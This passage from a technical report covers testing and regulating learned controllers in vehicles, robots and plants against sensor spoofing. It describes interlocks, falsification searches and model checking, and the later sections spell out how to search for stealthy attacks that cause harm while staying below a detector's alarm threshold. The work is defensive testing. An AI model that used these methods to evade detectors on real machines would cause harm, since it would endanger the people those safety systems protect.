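| Chemical plant | controlled shutdown | cooling, and valves that close in the right order | heat or pressure builds up |

A car can stop without knowing exactly where it is, so braking straight away is often better than driving on with an uncertain estimate of its position. On a motorway, it may be safer to slow down and pull over if the car still has a reliable view of the road. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight, and Dash and colleagues point out that a forced landing can let the attacker capture it. An industrial plant may take hours to shut down and needs some correct readings throughout. Closing every valve at once could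 cut off the cooling of a reaction that still produces heat.

### Interlocks with their own sensor

An interlock protects best if it shares neither sensors nor network connections with the policy. Suppose a policy would break its safety rule in 1% of runs and a shield fails to stop 1% of these violations. If the two failures are independent, one run in 10,000 ends in a violation. But if one run in 1,000 also contains a false reading that makes both fail, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000. Improving the shield's logic would hardly lower that rate, and an attacker can raise it by making such readings far more common.

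In the tank example, the separate high-level switch could be a float that cuts power to a spring-loaded inlet valve. An intruder would then have to tamper with the float, its wiring or the valve. A digital safety controller on the plant's network does not offer the same protection, as the Triton attack showed.

An interlock also saves time because it does not have to detect an attack. If the robot in the time budget has a separate distance sensor wired to its brakes, which respond within 0.1 seconds, the sensor can trigger them at 3.2 m. The robot travels 0.2 m before braking and 1 m while braking, and stops at the 2 m limit. It no longer needs the extra 0.8 m for detecting the attack.

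Simple interlocks suit rules about one measurable quantity, such as a level, pressure or distance. They cannot enforce the order of several tasks. An attacker may be able to spoof a separate distance sensor as well. A float can also stick, so someone has to test it regularly.

### The cost of stopping

An interlock that triggers too easily can cause costly downtime. A false alarm every two days, as in the earlier example with a 0.5 m threshold, might be tolerable for a warehouse robot that restarts in a minute, but it would be unworkable for a plant that takes a day to restart. Every shutdown and restart also carries risks.

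One solution is to install three sensors and stop the machine when at least two of them report danger. If each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, stopping for any one of them gives about a 3% chance of a false stop. Requiring two lowers it to about 0.03%, as long as their faults are independent. If one sensor fails to report danger, the other two can still stop the machine.

Voting helps less against an attacker who can reach two of the sensors and wants the machine to stop, because the attacker can cause harm just by triggering the safety system. A vehicle halted by a ghost wall, as the Autoware vehicle was, could block a road, and repeated shutdowns could cost a plant more than a small accident.

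Designers can make such attacks less rewarding with a graded response. A robot could slow to walking pace when a detector first raises an alarm, and stop only if its independent sensor also reports danger. Halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. If false stops remain frequent, however, operators may be tempted to bypass the interlock, which an attacker could exploit to cause an accident.

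## What testing and which rules should come before deployment?

Before deployment, developers should search for false readings that make the machine break its safety rule without raising an alarm. Ordinary test runs cannot replace this search. In one benchmark, up to 15,000 random simulations missed a failure that a targeted search found on its first attempt. None of the main rules for vehicles, robots or industrial plants requires such a search. The EU AI Act comes closest, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest and do not apply directly to cars.

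### Searching for failures

Falsification searches for inputs that make a specification's robustness value negative. A program proposes an input, simulates the system, calculates the robustness value and uses it to choose the next input. A negative value ends the search because that run is a counterexample, in which the simulated system breaks its specification.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input is seven throttle and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness value is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the value falls to about −0.2.

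Random sampling rarely combines almost full throttle with almost no braking, and it found no violation in 10 attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead had a language model propose the inputs and told it what each number represented, such as "throttle" or "brake". This method found a violation in the first simulation of all 10 attempts.

The tool ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 specifications against the tools in ARCH-COMP 2025, a yearly competition. But on a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet, it found a violation in only 1 of 10 attempts, while random sampling found one in all 10. The benchmarks are also public, so they may have been in the language model's training data.

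When a testing tool finds no violation, that is only weak evidence that a controller is safe. One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a steam condenser under neural-network control, which must hold its pressure between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. In 2025, a tool called FReaK found a violation of this rule in all 10 attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools with a reported result found a violation (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Someone who had used only the 2026 tools might have concluded that the controller was safe.

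*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that searches guided by reward work poorly on well-trained policies, because these policies earn high reward in most situations. Its method prioritizes difficult tasks instead, and took less than half the testing effort of random tests. For an STL-guided controller, testers can avoid this problem by guiding the search with the robustness value of the safety part alone, calculated from the machine's true movements.

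### Adding stealth to the search

In a security test, the search chooses sensor errors instead of throttle settings. *Stealthy attacks formalized as STL formulas for Falsification of CPS Security* (Chandratre, Hernandez Acosta and colleagues, 2023) expresses both stealth and harm in STL. The method works without knowledge of the system's dynamics or algorithms. In simulation, it found violations of both kinds of requirement on an inverted pendulum and an uncrewed aircraft.

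A companion paper, *Analysing CPS Security with Falsification on the Microsoft Flight Simulator* (Khandait, Chandratre and colleagues, 2023), puts the two conditions into one formula:

not ( always (detection probability ≤ a) and eventually (violation probability ≥ b) )

The system satisfies this formula if no attack is both hidden and harmful. A counterexample is therefore an attack that does harm while its risk of detection stays below the limit. For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, three attacks would score as follows:

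| Highest detection probability | Highest violation probability | Stealth value | Harm value | Robustness value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Only the third attack makes the value negative. The first is harmful but too easy to detect, and the second is well hidden but too weak.

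In the flight-simulator test, an Airbus A320neo was cruising on autopilot. The attack added a wave to the aileron and elevator commands for up to four seconds, and the search adjusted the wave's offset, height, frequency and phase. It found at least one attack that took the aircraft off its planned route while the autopilot stayed on. This shows that the method can work on a detailed simulator, but the test did not include attacks on the sensors. It also had no detector other than the autopilot's own protection, which switches the autopilot off in dangerous flight conditions.

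A wave with four settings is easy to search over, but it does not react to what the machine does. SVA chooses a new error at every step, so a search over waves alone could miss the most harmful attacks. Testers could use the search to find when the attack should start, how long it should last and which sensors it should affect, and use SVA or the maximum-cost attack to choose the error at each step.

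### Checking every false reading in a small model

A model checker can replace the search if the system is small enough. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, used one to find the worst that an attacker could do by changing one reading:

1. For every state the machine can reach, the program lists all false values within the perturbation bound.
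2. It gives each value to the policy and records the resulting action.
3. The model checker calculates the highest probability of a violation if the attacker always causes the worst of these actions.

They wrote their rules in a probabilistic temporal logic, which can express the probability of a collision within 100 steps. They compared the calculated worst case with two attacks that use the policy's gradient. One changes only the reading that most affects the chosen rule, and the other changes all readings regardless of the rule. The table shows how much each raised the probability of the unwanted event.

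| Event | Worst case, one reading | Attack aimed at the rule | General gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives around for ever with a passenger | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Robot collides with an obstacle | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

A tester who used only the general attack would have concluded that the taxi never strands a passenger, although the worst attack strands one every time. Even the attack aimed at the rule strands one only a quarter of the time. On the collision task, the general attack is slightly more effective than the "worst case" because it can change every reading.

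Gross and colleagues also retrained the taxi policy against one of these attacks for 5,000 episodes. That attack stopped working, but attacks on each of the other readings then succeeded with probability 1. Testing after retraining therefore has to repeat the earlier attacks and include new ones.

The method needs a complete model with a limited number of states, and these examples are small grid worlds and similar problems. It would not fit a robot with 44 continuous readings. But testers could apply both methods to a simplified version of the robot's task to estimate how many failures their search misses.

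### What clean runs prove

If a system completes n independent runs without a violation, the upper limit on its violation rate at 95% confidence is:

limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact formula and three of these run counts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the approximation and the figure of three billion.

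This upper limit on the violation rate applies only to the conditions the runs sampled. For the car with the speed limit, 15,000 random simulations without a violation would put the rate below 0.02%, yet a driver who keeps the accelerator fully pressed still breaks the speed limit every time. Similarly, 500 runs without a violation under random sensor errors put no upper limit on the rate of violations an attacker could cause.

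Estimates of how much of the input space is dangerous have the same weakness. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, five cars drive in a line and every gap has to stay above 7.5. A tool called Part-X found a violation in nine of 10 attempts, yet the results list its upper limit for the dangerous share of inputs as zero, which cannot be right if violations exist. Even a correct limit would be of little use for judging security, because an attacker needs only one dangerous input.

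Separate tests of the detector and the backup controller can also make the system look safer than it is, because their failures may not be independent, as with a policy and its shield. If each passes 300 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, and multiplying the two limits gives 0.01% for both failing together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a calculation that allows for dependence and gives a limit of about 0.5%. Passing 600 tests of the whole system gives the same limit, so testers might as well test the whole system.

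### A test plan

A useful plan would vary four things, with the detector and backup running throughout:

| | Weak attacker | Stronger attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | recorded safe runs and a simulator | the policy or the dynamics as well | the policy, the dynamics and the detector's settings |
| Sensors controlled | one | all on one connection | all except the interlock's own sensor |
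| Duration | a few control steps | several seconds | the whole run |
| Size of error | within the detector's allowance | just below the alarm threshold | any value, including hidden objects |

The weakest level of attacker knowledge is realistic, since Fan and colleagues needed no more than that to cause violations. The strongest level matters because the detector's settings may leak or an attacker may work them out.

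Tests should cover several attack durations because a system can withstand a short attack and fail under a slightly longer one. In a model analysed in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), attacks of one to eight steps did no harm, but an attack of nine steps could make the system unsafe without an alarm. For attacks lasting between 10 and 300 steps, the probability of an alarm by 11 steps after the attack ended was only about 13%. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* notes that an assessment before deployment can reveal sensor attacks that a residual detector misses until they have caused damage.

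The four rows give 81 combinations. For each one, testers would search for the most harmful attack, then run it 500 times from new random starting points. These runs have to be separate from the search because the search is not a random sample. The full set takes 40,500 simulated runs plus the searches.

Each run should record:

- whether the machine's true state broke the safety rule, and by how much;
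- whether and when the detector raised an alarm;
- how long the machine took to reach a safe state after the attack began.

A simulator provides the true state directly. On hardware, testers need an independent measurement that the attack cannot change, such as a camera system in the test hall.

Testers should repeat the plan with no attack, to measure how often the protections stop the machine unnecessarily, and with random errors of the same size, to measure how much of the damage comes from aiming the errors. They should also repeat the most harmful attacks with the detector and backup switched off, which *R-BED* recommends as a way to measure how much a protection contributes. If the attacks succeed 40% of the time without the protections and 2% with them, the protections are stopping most of the attacks, and a fault in them would be serious.

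Testers should report the highest violation rate of any combination, because an attacker can choose that combination. If one combination caused violations in 60% of runs and the other 80 caused none, the average would be only 0.7%. Even if no run violated the rules, testers would have to raise the upper limit on each combination's violation rate from 0.6% to about 1.5% to be 95% confident in all 81 limits at once.

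Tests on the real machine would cover only the worst cases, since thousands of runs would take too long. If the most harmful attack failed in all 29 runs, that would show with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 10% of the time on that machine. This is a modest result, but the runs would also reveal whether the simulator had missed something important.

### Which rules apply?

The rules differ in whom they bind, and most of them describe the threat in general terms.

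| Rule | Whom it binds | Date | Does it name sensor spoofing or adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | vehicle makers seeking approval in countries that apply it | in the EU, new models since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 | false satellite messages and interference with sensors, but not adversarial inputs |
| UN Regulation 157 | makers of automated lane-keeping systems | in force since January 2021 | neither, but refers to Regulation 155 |
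| ISO/SAE 21434 | nobody directly; a voluntary standard | August 2021 | sets out a process for assessing threats, without required defences against either |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | nobody directly; a voluntary specification | December 2024 | its scope covers AI errors and hardware faults, not attacks |
| EU Machinery Regulation | makers of machinery sold in the EU, including industrial robots | applies from 20 January 2027 | neither, but covers foreseeable malicious attempts |
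| EU Cyber Resilience Act | makers of connected products sold in the EU, except type-approved vehicles | reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | neither, but requires protection of data against manipulation |
| IEC 62443 | nobody directly; a voluntary series of standards | several parts, with system requirements from 2013 | neither, but requires checks on process inputs |
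| Government guidance on AI in operational technology | nobody; voluntary advice | December 2025 | warns about manipulated data and models |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | providers of high-risk AI systems | from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | adversarial inputs and data poisoning, but not sensor spoofing |

**Vehicles.** UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats, take measures against them and test whether the measures work. Manufacturers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise this work. The regulation's list of threats would probably cover a laser aimed at a lidar as interference with a sensor, but the regulation does not specify how strong an attack the car must withstand or how often the attack may succeed. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. A UN regulation takes at least six months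 to enter into force after adoption, so this one does not yet bind anyone.

The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so Regulation 155 does not cover robotaxis there. In 2022 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, published voluntary cybersecurity advice that is more specific than any of the binding texts. The agency asks manufacturers to consider false satellite signals, lidar and radar spoofing, camera blinding, and inputs that cause machine learning systems to make false detections.

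**Robots.** The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Because spoofing attacks have been published, a robot maker would find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable. The regulation also requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour, so a policy whose weights stay fixed after training may be exempt. The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection for data inside the robot, but a lidar that measures a false distance and transmits it unaltered could still comply.

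**Industrial plants.** IEC 62443 becomes binding only through a contract or a law. Its system requirements include checking the content of process inputs and moving outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. These protections would help a tank like the one in the earlier example, but a plausible false level reading would pass a simple range check. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The document recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms but sets no test for falsified readings.

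For high-risk AI systems, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model fail. It also suggests backup or fail-safe plans for robustness. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

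The listed uses include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical production is not among them, so a distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi would fall outside this category even if it were in the EU. Cars are covered by separate type-approval law, and the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

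### What no rule requires

None of these texts requires a manufacturer to measure how often false readings make the machine break its safety rule. They set no perturbation bound, no minimum number of runs and no maximum violation rate, and they do not require tests against an attacker who knows the detector. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, but it lets the provider choose both. A provider could therefore measure the violation rate under random sensor noise instead of under attack.

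None of them requires an interlock with its own sensor specifically as a defence against spoofing, or a limit on how much sensor error can go undetected. They also do not require an STL specification, though one would give regulators an exact rule for counting violations.

Until regulators fill these gaps, buyers can put the requirements into their contracts. A plant operator could ask the supplier for the highest violation rate under attack, the attacker's assumed knowledge and access, and the number of simulations used to search for attacks. The operator could also insist on running its own attacks before accepting the controller, since a supplier that chooses every attack can avoid the ones its product fails.
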